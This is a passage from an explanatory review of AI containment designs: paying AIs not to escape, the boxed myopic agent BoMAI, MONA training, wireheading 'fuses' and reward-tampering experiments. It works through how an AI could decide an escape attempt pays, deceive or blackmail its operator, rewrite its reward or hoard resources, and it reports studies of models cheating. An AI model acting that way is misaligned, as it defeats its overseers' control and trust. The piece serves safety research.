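The AI will discount the offer if it doubts that anyone will pay. Suppose freedom is worth 1,000 to the AI, while being captured or staying without a deal is worth nothing, and the AI thinks there is a one in five chance of payment. If it has a 1% chance of escaping, an attempt is worth 10, so the offer has to be worth more than 50. If it has a 50% chance, an attempt is worth 500, so the offer has to be worth more than 2,500, which is more than freedom itself is worth and more than anyone could plausibly offer.

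This is why Redwood Research focuses on early systems. It expects that a powerful AI whose wants keep growing with its resources would ignore an offer and try to take over. But an early AI with such wants might accept, because it has little chance of winning and a later AI with different goals could ruin its plans as well as the humans'. Its help in preventing that outcome could be worth a lot to people, so they could offer it a lot in return.

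*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is less confident that both sides would gain, putting the chance of a large and clearly recognisable range of acceptable terms below 80%. Progress might be so fast that AIs quickly go from being controllable without payment to being too powerful to pay off. A company also can't promise part of the distant future on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it.

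AIs with modest wants, which Shulman hoped would be easier to live with, also pose a dilemma. If an AI's wants take almost no resources to satisfy, it may be wrong to make the AI earn what it wants, but satisfying those wants unconditionally leaves developers less to bargain with. This matters less for containment than for getting the AI's help in exchange, because a contented AI already has less reason to leave.

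A promise not to escape is one of the harder things to get from an AI in a deal, because the AI can't prove today that it won't try to leave next month. By contrast, an AI that admits to having deliberately failed a test can prove it by doing the task properly. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* expresses the most optimism about deals for evidence of misalignment that people can check immediately. Deals may therefore be better at revealing that an AI wants to escape than at preventing it from escaping.

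### Knowing what the AI values

To set any of these incentives, designers have to know what the AI values. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises this difficulty by asking, "What does an AI even 'want' anyway?" Asking the AI may not help, since an AI that is planning to escape has a reason to lie.

Carlsmith suggests offering things that are useful for many goals, such as limited control over an isolated computer cluster or a say in what happens to later copies of the AI. People who fear that an AI will escape to get resources and freedom already assume that it wants them. The offer can also reveal more about the AI's goals. For instance, an AI might say it only wants to help users, then accept the cluster and use it for something very strange. Its developers would learn that it had lied, and perhaps what to offer it next.

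The drawback is that computers and freedom would also help an AI escape. A generous reward could raise p as well as the value of staying, so operators have to check that what they offer is compatible with the box.

Whether an AI tries to escape depends on the value it expects from escaping, whether or not that expectation is correct. An incentive designed to make escape self-defeating can therefore fail if the AI misunderstands it, even if the designers set it up correctly.

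The condition also assumes that the AI has stable values and acts on them consistently, but current systems may behave as if they have different goals in different conversations. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that deals can work without perfect consistency, as long as the AI behaves better when people make an offer and responds to whether they keep it. That standard is reasonable for a deal that buys information, but it is too low for a design meant to make escape never worth attempting, because one copy that values freedom differently could get out.

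### Large stakes and small chances

If an AI values freedom at a billion, staying at 10 and capture at 0, an escape attempt is worth making once its chance of success exceeds one in 100 million. No operator could be sure of keeping the chance below that. Making staying a hundred times as valuable raises the threshold only to one in a million.

Designers can respond by capping the AI's utility, as Bostrom did with his tokens, or by trying to give it wants that are easy to satisfy. This helps if the AI can get nearly everything it values without leaving. But a limited goal can still leave a small reason to want more, as Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips shows. Even a small gain makes escape worth attempting if the AI loses nothing when an attempt fails.

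An AI may also have several kinds of wants. Carlsmith is most optimistic about appealing to those that concern the near future or need few resources. If the AI also has an unlimited want, a reward that satisfies the others makes staying more attractive but may not be enough to keep it from trying to escape. Other AIs could also increase the reward needed by offering it a share of whatever they gain from a rebellion.

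### Being believed

Redwood Research sees making commitments credible as the main difficulty. It draws on political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational opponents sometimes fight a war that harms them both instead of reaching an agreement. Each side may hide how strong it is, neither may be willing to divide what they are fighting over, or they may not trust each other to keep an agreement.

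A confined AI has unusually good reasons to distrust its operators. They control most of what it sees and can train it to believe falsehoods. If they put money in an account for it, they can probably take the money back. When considering an offer, the AI may also worry that they will use anything it reveals against it.

Developers have given AIs more reason for doubt by making false offers during tests. In one experiment, Anthropic told a model that if it revealed its true goal, the company would deploy it and let it spend at least three-fifths of its time coding. Carlsmith understands that Anthropic didn't honor the offer.

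Making deals with an AI conflicts with other containment methods, because the AI has to trust the developers' offers. Staged temptations and simulated worlds work only if the AI believes something false, and an AI that often encounters them may mistake a genuine offer for another test.

Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic about persuading an AI that an offer is real, as long as people have made sure they will keep it. A very capable AI should be good at finding out the truth, and in this case its operators want it to. They could help by reserving one communication channel in which they never lie, or by putting evidence of their commitment in public records that would be hard to fake.

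Operators can also avoid long-term promises by rewarding the AI immediately, in a form it can check and nobody can take back. This is probably the easiest way to make an offer believable, but it appeals mainly to an AI that wants something now. It is less useful against an AI with plans for the distant future, which is the kind most likely to value freedom highly.

### Taking the reward without earning it

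If a reward exists outside the box, an escaped AI may be able to take it. Suppose operators reward an AI with time on a computer cluster. An AI that breaks into the cluster can have all the time it wants, so a larger reward makes staying more attractive, but never more attractive than escaping. Such rewards can still discourage an attempt that might fail, but not one that the AI is certain will succeed.

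Carlsmith accepts that rewards do much less to restrain an AI that could easily overpower people, but thinks they are more promising for weaker systems. He points out that some benefits last only while people remain in charge. For example, if the law protects an AI from mistreatment, the AI would lose that protection by overthrowing the government that enforces it. But an AI strong enough to do that may not need the protection. Bostrom's operators could destroy their tokens before the AI reached them, but only if they noticed the attempt in time.

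Rewards from outside therefore work best at discouraging an escape attempt that might fail. To discourage one that would certainly succeed, designers have proposed changing the AI's own reward or goals to remove the gain from escaping. The AI's reward could end when it leaves the box, an escaped AI could be allowed to give itself the maximum reward so that it has no reason to do anything more, or the AI's final goal could be to shut down.

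## An agent whose reward ends when the door opens

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) is a design for an AI that stops earning reward before anything it does can affect the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter presented it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) as an exception to Omohundro's argument that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power. They call an agent "unambitious" if it would have no use for power outside its box. They revised the mathematics in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). Nobody could run BoMAI on a real computer, but it is defined precisely enough to prove theorems about.

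### The room and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Each episode has a limited number of steps. At each step, BoMAI displays a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. For example, the operator might ask for a research proposal, question the AI about the proposal's weak points and reward good answers.

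The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. An operator must return to start the next episode, and the door then locks again.

No information should leave the room while the door is closed. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, then a concrete box, a second vacuum, and a second concrete box with a cage that blocks radio waves. The computer sits in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. It runs a formally verified operating system with no outside connection. The researchers think a nation or a large company could afford this setup.

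The operator is there to issue the reward, not to make the AI safe. If a program can check the task, it can issue the reward instead. Tasks such as making a good argument need a human, because nobody knows how to score them automatically.

### One episode in numbers

BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward for that episode. Changing the outside world therefore can't increase the reward it is trying to maximise.

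Suppose an episode has ten steps and good work earns 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. After five steps, the agent has earned 4 and sees a way to persuade the operator to go out and run a program. The program would give the agent control over its own rewards, so it would get the maximum of 10 in every later episode. But if the door opened, the agent would lose the reward for the five remaining steps.

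| | Keep working | Send the operator out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This episode | 8 | 4 |
| The next 100 episodes | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total that a myopic agent counts | 8 | 4 |
| Total that a far-sighted agent counts | 808 | 1,004 |

The far-sighted agent sends the operator out. If failure would leave it with later rewards of 8 per episode, it should try the plan whenever the chance of success is above 2%. The myopic agent keeps working even if the plan is certain to succeed and the later rewards are a billion times larger, so it never meets the general condition for escape, which requires freedom to be worth more to it than staying.

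Unlike a far-sighted AI, a myopic agent gains nothing by waiting until after the episode for a better chance to escape, so its good behaviour is less likely to be a pretence. It also has no reason to resist operators who plan to retrain or delete it afterwards.

However, the design doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid harm. If, on the last step, a message that causes trouble outside and a harmless one would both earn full reward, BoMAI values them equally and chooses between them arbitrarily. An arbitrary choice is unlikely to be an elaborate plan to take power, but the agent won't try to protect people outside either.

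The argument also works only if the room is sealed. Suppose a hidden channel let the agent reach the outside world and take control of its rewards after two steps. It would earn 1.6 from the first two steps and 8 from the remaining eight, or 9.6 instead of 8, so even a myopic agent would use the channel. Cohen and colleagues designed the room to block every known way for information to travel, but Lampson worried about channels nobody had thought of. BoMAI therefore still needs a very good box, though the box has to hold only until the end of each episode.

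### What the agent believes

Even if power outside is useless to the agent, the agent may not know it, because BoMAI has to learn how its world works. It considers a vast collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the operator's next reply and reward from everything that has happened so far. At the start of each episode, it picks the model most probable given its experience and plans as if that model were true.

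Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent could model its reward as either the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. Both models make the same predictions as long as nobody has ever altered the memory, so the agent can't tell from experience which is right.

The difference matters because somebody could alter the memory after the operator leaves. An agent using the second model might try to trick the operator into arranging this, hoping to turn its 8 into a 10 for an episode that is already over. It would then have a reason to influence the outside world, even though the designers had set up the room to give it none. Cohen and his co-authors conclude that showing what can affect an agent's reward isn't enough to show that the agent will behave well.

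### A penalty on memory

Their remedy is to make models of the dangerous kind less probable from the start. Each model works in two phases. During an episode, it must predict the replies and rewards using a working memory of only ℓ cells, each of which holds one bit. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory but can't output any predictions. The 2019 paper gives each model a prior, meaning its probability before the agent has any experience, that is proportional to

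β^ℓ,

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The prior also depends on which program the model is, but the penalty comes from this term, since each extra memory cell multiplies the probability by β.

If the reward is whatever the operator types, a model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and update it afterwards. If the reward instead depends on what happens after the operator leaves, the model has to compute those later events before it can output the reward, so it has to use some of its limited memory to represent part of the outside world.

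Suppose this takes ten extra cells. The dangerous model then starts out 1,024 times less probable than the safe one if β is 1/2, and ten billion times less probable if β is 1/10. As long as the two models make identical predictions, experience never changes this ratio.

The 2021 paper also penalises a program's internal states, since a program can use these to store information too. If a program has S states and there are N programs with that many states, its prior is proportional to

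β^(ℓ + log₂ S) / (S² × N).

Doubling the number of states changes the exponent by the same amount as adding one memory cell. The divisor also grows with the number of states, which makes programs with more states even less probable.

A severe penalty can slow learning. Suppose an accurate model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one, and each episode's evidence doubles the accurate model's probability relative to the crude one's. If β is 1/2, the accurate model catches up after 1,000 episodes. If β is 1/10, it takes about 3,300.

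The remedy depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any dangerous model that predicts almost perfectly needs more memory than a true model of the world. This is plausible because modelling the room and the outside world together should take more memory than modelling the room alone. But a false model might save memory in some way that nobody has thought of.

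They looked for evidence in ten simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median and compared the width of its widest layer with the number of quantities needed to describe the task. A pendulum task with 3 quantities needed a width of 8, while a difficult walking task with 24 needed 1,600. The trend was uneven, since an easier walking task with the same 24 quantities needed only 400.

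This is weak evidence, and they say it doesn't settle the matter. The networks choose actions, which isn't the same as modelling a world, and the tasks differ in difficulty as well as size. A better test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data.

Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* lists prize-winning comments on the design, including one by David Krueger that bears on this assumption. He suggested that a model might reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. A good model of the room already has to predict what the operator will think, and the operator thinks about the outside world. If a model can reuse that simulation, the dangerous kind of model may need little or no extra memory.

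### The two theorems

The first theorem is that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor would. The mentor is a second person, separate from the operator, who sometimes chooses the agent's actions for a whole episode. This lets the agent learn about unfamiliar actions without trying them at random. The chance that the mentor takes over is

min(1, η × expected information gain),

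where η is a constant and the information gain is how much the agent expects to learn from the episode. The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the chance shrinks towards zero.

If V is the expected reward in an episode, the theorem says that, with probability 1,

lim inf (V for BoMAI − V for the mentor) ≥ 0

as the number of episodes grows. In other words, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by any given amount in only finitely many episodes. This requires the true world and the mentor's true way of acting to be among the possibilities that the agent considers. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than any human, because it would draw every possible inference from its observations, but they present this as speculation.

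The second theorem is about ambition. They call a model "benign" if the reward it predicts for an episode doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. The theorem says that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. After enough episodes, the model that BoMAI picks predicts almost perfectly.
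2. If the memory penalty is severe enough, that model very probably uses no more memory than a true model of the world.
3. By the Space Requirements Assumption, any dangerous model that predicts this well uses more memory than a true one.
4. The model that BoMAI picks is therefore benign.

"Asymptotically" in the 2019 title means that these results hold in the long run. Under the second theorem, the agent will probably become unambitious at some point and stay that way, but that point could come after the hundredth episode or the trillionth. The theorem puts no limit on the harm the agent might do before then. Designers also can't use it to work out how small β has to be for a given level of safety.

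The theorems also don't establish which result comes first. The danger is that an agent becomes very capable while it still thinks outside events might affect its reward.

### Before the agent has learned

Cohen and colleagues admit they can offer only informal arguments about this period. They expect the agent to learn very quickly that its reward ends if the door opens early, and the mentor could demonstrate this repeatedly. They think the agent would learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. They call this argument "hand-waving", but add that nobody had proved even eventual unambitiousness for any other generally intelligent algorithm.

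The argument is reasonable for simple mistakes about the door, but less convincing for the model in which reward is whatever the computer's memory holds. That model also predicts zero reward after the door opens early, unless somebody alters the memory. The mentor's demonstrations would therefore fit both models equally well, and only the memory penalty would count against the dangerous one.

The largest prize Cohen lists, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about simulated aliens. A short program can describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings eventually evolve. These beings might work out that an agent is using their universe as a world-model, and predict its observations accurately so that the agent keeps relying on them. They could then make one false prediction at an important moment to influence what the agent does.

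BoMAI considers every model that a computer could run, so it can't exclude this one just because it sounds far-fetched. If the theorem's assumptions hold, the agent probably stops relying on such a model eventually, but that may be too late if the model needs to mislead it only once.

### Manipulating the operator

Ending the reward when the door opens removes the agent's reason to influence the outside world, but not its reason to influence the operator, who types the rewards. The agent gets the same reward for a convincing answer as for a correct one. Christiano won a prize for pointing out that answers can look good without being good. This is a practical concern because there is evidence that current AI is more persuasive than skilled humans.

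The rule about the door can even give the agent a reason to lie. Suppose the operator asks after five steps whether the air in the room is going bad. If it is, a truthful answer makes the operator leave, and the agent ends up with a total reward of 4. A false reassurance could earn it 8, as long as the operator stays well enough to keep typing. To deal with this, the designers could install a separate air monitor or have the operator enter one reward for the whole episode just before leaving.

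Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI might deceive the operator, but they don't consider this dangerous, because people can correct it by trial and error. If a proposal is faulty, the operators learn something about the problem. They can then go back in and ask for the best argument that the next proposal will fail, which makes them better at judging the one after that.

This works best if the operators can discover the fault without much harm, as with a faulty proof, which wastes some time. A faulty safety plan for a dangerous machine might leave no operators alive to go back in.

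The agent might also try to blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside unless it gets high rewards. Cohen and his co-authors take this more seriously, since an agent that doesn't care about the outside world has no reason to call off the threat. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, knowingly or unknowingly, so the operator can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. This is a good answer to an open threat, because the operator can discard everything from that episode, but it doesn't help an operator who notices nothing wrong and leaves with what looks like a useful result.

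The 2021 paper suggests two variants that should produce more accurate answers. In one, two agents in the room debate a yes-or-no question and the operator decides who is right. One agent earns reward for "yes" and the other for "no", so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. Without the room, either agent could gain by seizing power outside and settling the debate in its favour.

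The other variant rewards the agent for improving the operator's forecasts. At the end of the episode, the operator reads about a possible event and types in the probability, c, that it will happen. The agent tries to maximise its expected score, which is log c if the event happens and log (1 − c) if it doesn't. If the event happens, raising the operator's estimate from 50% to 80% improves the score from about −0.69 to −0.22.

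The agent could improve its score by causing the events it predicts, so the design separates forecasting from planning. The agent predicts future events from a log of past ones and doesn't treat the future log as something its actions can change. This should make deception less attractive, but the agent could still mislead the operator about anything that doesn't affect the forecast.

### Advice that people carry out later

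People run BoMAI to get ideas they can use outside the room. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to propose groundbreaking research if the operator supplies enough data about cancer. But the operator has to reward the proposal before anyone can test it, and a harmful side effect that appears ten years later can't reduce a reward the agent has already received.

BoMAI is a large improvement over an agent that is trying to do harm, because it has no reason to make its advice harmful. An AI that wanted power could hide steps towards it in a research plan, but BoMAI would gain nothing by doing so. Any harm from its advice would therefore be accidental, and people already deal with accidental harm from the advice of human experts.

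This still does not make the advice safe. Dai won another prize for describing a plausible dangerous side effect. For example, the agent might earn high rewards by giving the operator very appealing ideas, which the operator then spreads after leaving. The agent wouldn't care whether the ideas spread, but whatever made them persuasive in the room could also make them persuasive outside. Longer episodes increase this risk because the agent has more time to influence the operator.

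Dai also objected to Cohen's use of the word "benign" for the agent. The published papers call it "unambitious", which is more accurate because an agent with no plans for the world can still damage it.

### From the theorem to trained systems

Cohen and colleagues describe BoMAI as "wildly intractable" because it would have to simulate the entire world, and many other possible worlds, inside a computer that is itself part of the world. They compare it to minimax, an idealised method for choosing moves in a game by considering every possible reply. Minimax can't play a perfect game of Go in practice, but it came before AlphaZero, a program that plays Go extremely well. They hope BoMAI will similarly help people design a practical system.

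The harder problem may be that practical systems learn differently from BoMAI. BoMAI explicitly searches for the actions that will bring the most reward in the current episode, so its designers know what it is trying to do. A trained neural network may pursue something other than its reward. Suppose developers train a network in BoMAI's room, and it learns to give answers that impress the operator. Its goal might be reward in the current episode or influence in general. Both goals would produce the same behaviour in the room, but wanting influence could give it a reason to leave.

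This resembles the problem of the two world-models, because more than one explanation fits the training record. BoMAI has a prior that favours the safe explanation, but an ordinary neural network has no comparable prior over goals. Ending the reward when the door opens would be a poor deterrent for agents like those at OpenAI that ended their own runs to help others.

More recent work tries to make training itself short-sighted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so training can produce long plans to cheat. *MONA* (2025), whose name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", proposes giving each action credit only for

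r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's approval. The approval reflects how much the overseer thinks the action has improved the agent's future prospects. The agent can therefore learn to take useful preparatory steps, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose an AI first sorts a company's expenses and then writes a report, which an automatic check scores. Honest sorting leads to a score of 0.7, but the AI could get 1 by moving awkward expenses into a category that the check ignores. Ordinary training credits the first step with the later score, so the AI learns to hide the expenses. MONA credits the first step only with the overseer's rating of that step. If the overseer rates honest sorting 0.6 and moving the expenses 0.2, the AI learns to sort honestly, even though this lowers its final score.

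An AI can still learn to fool the overseer within a single step. *MONA* accepts this limitation, arguing that such cheating is easier to deal with than a scheme spread over many steps. That seems right, because the overseer has to judge only one action rather than work out how several innocent-looking actions fit together. The paper also argues that the AI has no reason to learn strategies the overseer can't understand, since they earn no extra approval and probably have drawbacks.

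The drawback is that the AI may not learn good plans that the overseer can't recognize as good. A chess program trained this way might never learn a brilliant sacrifice if the overseer thought it was a blunder. A developer who wants such plans can give later rewards more influence over training, but this also makes multi-step cheating more likely.

MONA is much closer to practical use than BoMAI because it changes how developers train an agent and doesn't require a sealed room or a simulation of the world. It also trains the agent to optimize only one step at a time, whereas BoMAI can spend a whole episode trying to influence the operator. But MONA offers no theorem that the trained agent will be indifferent to power outside its box. It removes one source of long-term scheming, the credit that training gives to early steps in a successful plan. A language model could still have picked up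 longer-term goals from its training text, or from other training that rewarded long plans.

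## An escaped AI that rewards itself and stops

BoMAI's reward ends when the door opens so that it has nothing to gain outside. Another proposal is for an AI that escapes anyway. An AI capable enough to break its restraints may also be able to reach whatever issues its reward and give itself the maximum, which would leave it no reason to do anything more. Designers usually try to prevent this behavior, called wireheading, but here it would work like a fuse, stopping an AI that had become powerful enough to escape.

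### Turchin's two versions

Turchin first proposed the fuse in 2017 in *Wireheading bomb*, and he lists it among the last-resort measures in his layered model. In one version, developers leave the reward function, the part of the program that calculates the reward, in plain view in the AI's source code. Suppose the function gives 1 point for each problem solved, up to 10 points an hour. An AI that gets into its own code to make itself more intelligent can replace the calculation with the number 10. Turchin expected the AI to stop there, which would end any attempt at self-improvement.

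In the other version, developers lock the reward function in a cryptographically protected box that the AI can't alter. They keep secret a string of numbers that makes the box issue the maximum reward. If the AI escapes, people can leave the string wherever the AI might read it. Turchin thought this had an advantage over an ordinary off-switch, because an AI that knew the string existed would want people to use it. In Bostrom's scheme, by contrast, the operators would destroy their secret tokens if the AI rebelled.

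Turchin also suggested guarding the reward with a task of known difficulty, such as breaking a particular cipher. The AI would keep working unless it improved enough to complete the task, in which case it would reach the reward and stop. It might also produce some useful mathematics in the process.

The right difficulty is hard to choose, because a large enough reward makes an attempt worthwhile long before it is likely to succeed. A cipher could also give the AI a new reason to escape, because a key search that would take 100 years on its own computer would take one year on 100 such computers. And the fuse has to blow before the AI can do serious damage, but an AI might find a flaw in its sandbox well before it can break a cipher.

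### From maximum reward to stopping

Even an AI that has taken the maximum reward may not stop. Suppose it receives a reward of r at every step for as long as it controls the mechanism. Let γ be the discount, meaning the present value of one unit of reward that arrives a step later, and let q be the chance of keeping control from one step to the next. The expected total is

r + γqr + (γq)²r + … = r / (1 − γq).

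If r is 1 and both γ and q are 0.99, the total is about 50. If the AI makes its control of the mechanism completely secure, q rises to 1 and the total rises to 100, almost double what it could otherwise expect. Protecting the mechanism would be worthwhile even if the AI had to give up all its reward for the next 34 steps to do it.

Power cuts and hardware faults threaten the reward mechanism, and so do people who might switch the AI off or take the reward back. An AI that has wireheaded therefore still has a motive to act against people.

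A larger reward doesn't solve this. If r is 1,000, perfect protection adds about 50,000 to the total instead of 50. Turchin sometimes described the reward as infinite, but then every action with any chance of leading to it has infinite expected value, so the calculation no longer gives the AI a reason to prefer stopping.

An AI that plans ahead seems less likely than some animals to stop doing everything else once it can reward itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre. The rats pressed it so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep. A rat presumably doesn't work out that starving will end its supply, but an AI that plans ahead could foresee a similar threat to its reward.

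The main example in "Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" is an agent that tampers with its reward and then carries on working. The agent moves around a grid and pushes objects into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there, but the reward function at first favours rocks. The agent can have this corrected by visiting the user, and it can also change the value of rocks or diamonds itself by standing on certain squares. The best plan for a standard agent is to make both valuable and then collect both. It gets more reward for its work after tampering, but it still has to do the work. An exposed reward function would stop an escaped AI only if the AI could completely cut the link between its reward and the world.

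Replies to *Wireheading bomb* raised other doubts. An AI that can edit its code may be able to raise the limit on its reward, much as the AI that plays *Super Mario Brothers* looks for somewhere to store a bigger score. If it can't get any more reward, all its actions have the same expected value, so doing nothing is one of many equally good choices. Even if it does stop, programs it started earlier may keep running.

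### A fortress around a camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also expect a sufficiently advanced agent to take over its own reward, but they don't expect it to stop afterwards.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains their argument in plain terms, with the example of a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 to show how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and tries to maximise it. The displayed number and the one the camera records have always matched, so the agent, like BoMAI, can't tell which of the two is its reward.

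The agent can settle the question by putting a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the paper has a 1 on it, the agent receives a reward of 1 whatever number the box displays. From then on, it focuses on what the camera sees.

With the paper in place, the agent keeps collecting energy to build a fortress around the camera instead of stopping, because more energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage the camera. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, people would end up without enough energy for things like growing food.

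The benefit of extra safety soon becomes tiny. With the numbers above, raising q from 0.9999 to 1 adds only about 1 to a total of 99. But an agent that already gets full reward at every step has no better use for its resources, so even a tiny gain is worth pursuing if doing so doesn't reduce its reward.

The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent could gain enough power to defeat people. An agent that might lose would have to weigh the risk. Suppose people would leave it alone and keep its power on, so that q is 0.9999 and its expected total is about 99. If attacking them carries a 5% risk that the agent is destroyed immediately, but would otherwise make q equal to 1, an attack is worth only 95. If the risk is 0.5%, an attack is worth 99.5. A promise to leave the AI in peace could therefore restrain a fairly weak AI, but Turchin wanted the fuse for an AI that had already beaten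 every other defence.

### An AI that wants the code too much

An AI could also be dangerous before it gets the maximum reward. Turchin reports two objections that Stuart Armstrong, one of the designers of the counterfactual oracle, made on Facebook. The first is that the AI might create other agents to protect it while it receives its reward. The second is that it might guess that the code exists and then aim only to make people use it, perhaps by behaving so badly that they have to. A reply to the 2017 post makes the second objection in almost the same words, so it may not have originated with Armstrong.

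If the AI values the code highly enough, even a small chance of getting it would make an attack worthwhile. Operators could avoid this by promising never to release the code in response to an attack, but then they couldn't use it as a last resort. They could keep its existence secret, but then they would lose the advantage Turchin claimed for it, that the AI would cooperate in its own shutdown.

In his replies, Turchin agreed that additional agents could be a problem, and suggested using the code before the AI created many of them. He considered the other objection more serious, because the code could turn a safe AI into a dangerous "addict". In 2021 he thought codes that give the AI an infinite penalty were more promising, since people could use them to keep it out of certain places. Using codes this way would be a threat, so Carlsmith's objections to threatening AIs would apply.

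An AI's interest in the reward mechanism can cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A fuse that makes the mechanism more attractive could encourage similar attacks, unless the AI can reach the reward without going through anyone else's property.

### Goals that would let it stop

The reason to protect a reward comes from caring about later rewards, so it depends heavily on γ. With r equal to 1, the totals are:

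| Discount γ | Total if q = 0.99 | Total if q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 |

An AI that cares only about the present step gains nothing from protection. But it also has no reason to spend many steps escaping and seizing its reward, so its operators would rarely need a fuse. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness as one of several remedies, another being to train an AI to imitate people, and they have concerns about all of them.

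A goal that the AI can permanently complete would also help. If it values only having received the code at least once, it loses nothing when somebody later switches it off. It might still keep checking that it really received the code, as Bostrom's AI keeps counting its 32 paperclips. Designers could instead leave out the reward and make shutdown itself the goal.

A 2026 forum proposal for containment by wireheading aimed to stop the AI from reasoning about the future. Its author argued that a capable AI would find it could get value faster from a simulation inside its own mind than from the outside world. If it also lost any notion of a next moment, it couldn't make plans or protect itself. Operators could recognise this state because the AI would stop responding to a series of inputs. The author admitted that nobody knows how to produce this state on existing computers. The closest available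 substitute is an AI stuck in a loop of high reward, which the author conceded would have something extremely valuable to protect.

### AIs that leave their reward alone

The fuse also requires an AI that wants reward itself, and some researchers are trying to build AIs that don't. Everitt and colleagues analyse a design in which the agent judges possible futures by the reward function it has now. A standard agent at step k maximises the sum of

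R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

over future steps t, where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. It can therefore gain by changing Θₜ. The alternative design replaces Θₜ with Θₖ, the function in force when the agent makes its plan. Changing the function later can't make a plan score higher, except by changing what the agent goes on to do.

That exception leads to two kinds of agent. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, one considers how a new reward function would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user, keeps its faulty function and collects rocks. The other ignores this effect, lets the user correct the function and collects diamonds. Neither gives itself extra reward, so neither would set off Turchin's fuse, and successfully preventing reward tampering would therefore make the fuse useless.

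### Whether trained models want reward

Simple agents can learn to take a reward they haven't earned. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents with a limited reward that could be satisfied, like hunger. In a task with a locked door and a key, the agents succeeded in 71 of 80 training runs. When the researchers added an action that tampered with the reward, success at the task fell to 2 of 80. In another task, successes fell from 20 out of 20 to none, although the researchers had expected six.

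The experiment supports the idea that an agent with easy access to its reward will stop doing its task. It also shows that the fuse can blow in agents that pose no danger. The grids contained no people who might take the reward away, so the experiment doesn't test whether the agents would have defended it.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two fairly small language models on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing simple arithmetic and summarising news articles. In one condition, an outside measure determined the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

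The clearest case was a Llama model that wrote summaries. When it controlled its own reward, it gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, but its summaries scored about 0.05 on the outside measure. When the reward came from outside, its summaries scored about 0.20. Models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 when their grades set the reward and by 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. But taking unearned reward doesn't always stop a model from working. The other model, from Mistral, still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

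Africa and Ting also prove that tampering beats honest work if tampering always gives the maximum reward and honest work doesn't. Their proof assumes that the agent can tamper at every step, whatever has happened before, which amounts to setting q to 1. An escaped AI would have to secure that ability for itself.

Larger models vary widely in how often they cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found much more cheating on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones, though only nine of its problems were ambiguous. Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones, but the results don't rule out that cheating had merely moved to harder tasks.

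Cheating on a task falls well short of taking control of the mechanism that issues the reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so less than 1% of the time, and only after this rather artificial training, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate the behaviour.

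None of these rates shows whether a model cares about reward or has just learned a few tricks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing what models believed about their grader, the automatic process that scores their answers. They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training:

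1. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty.
2. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
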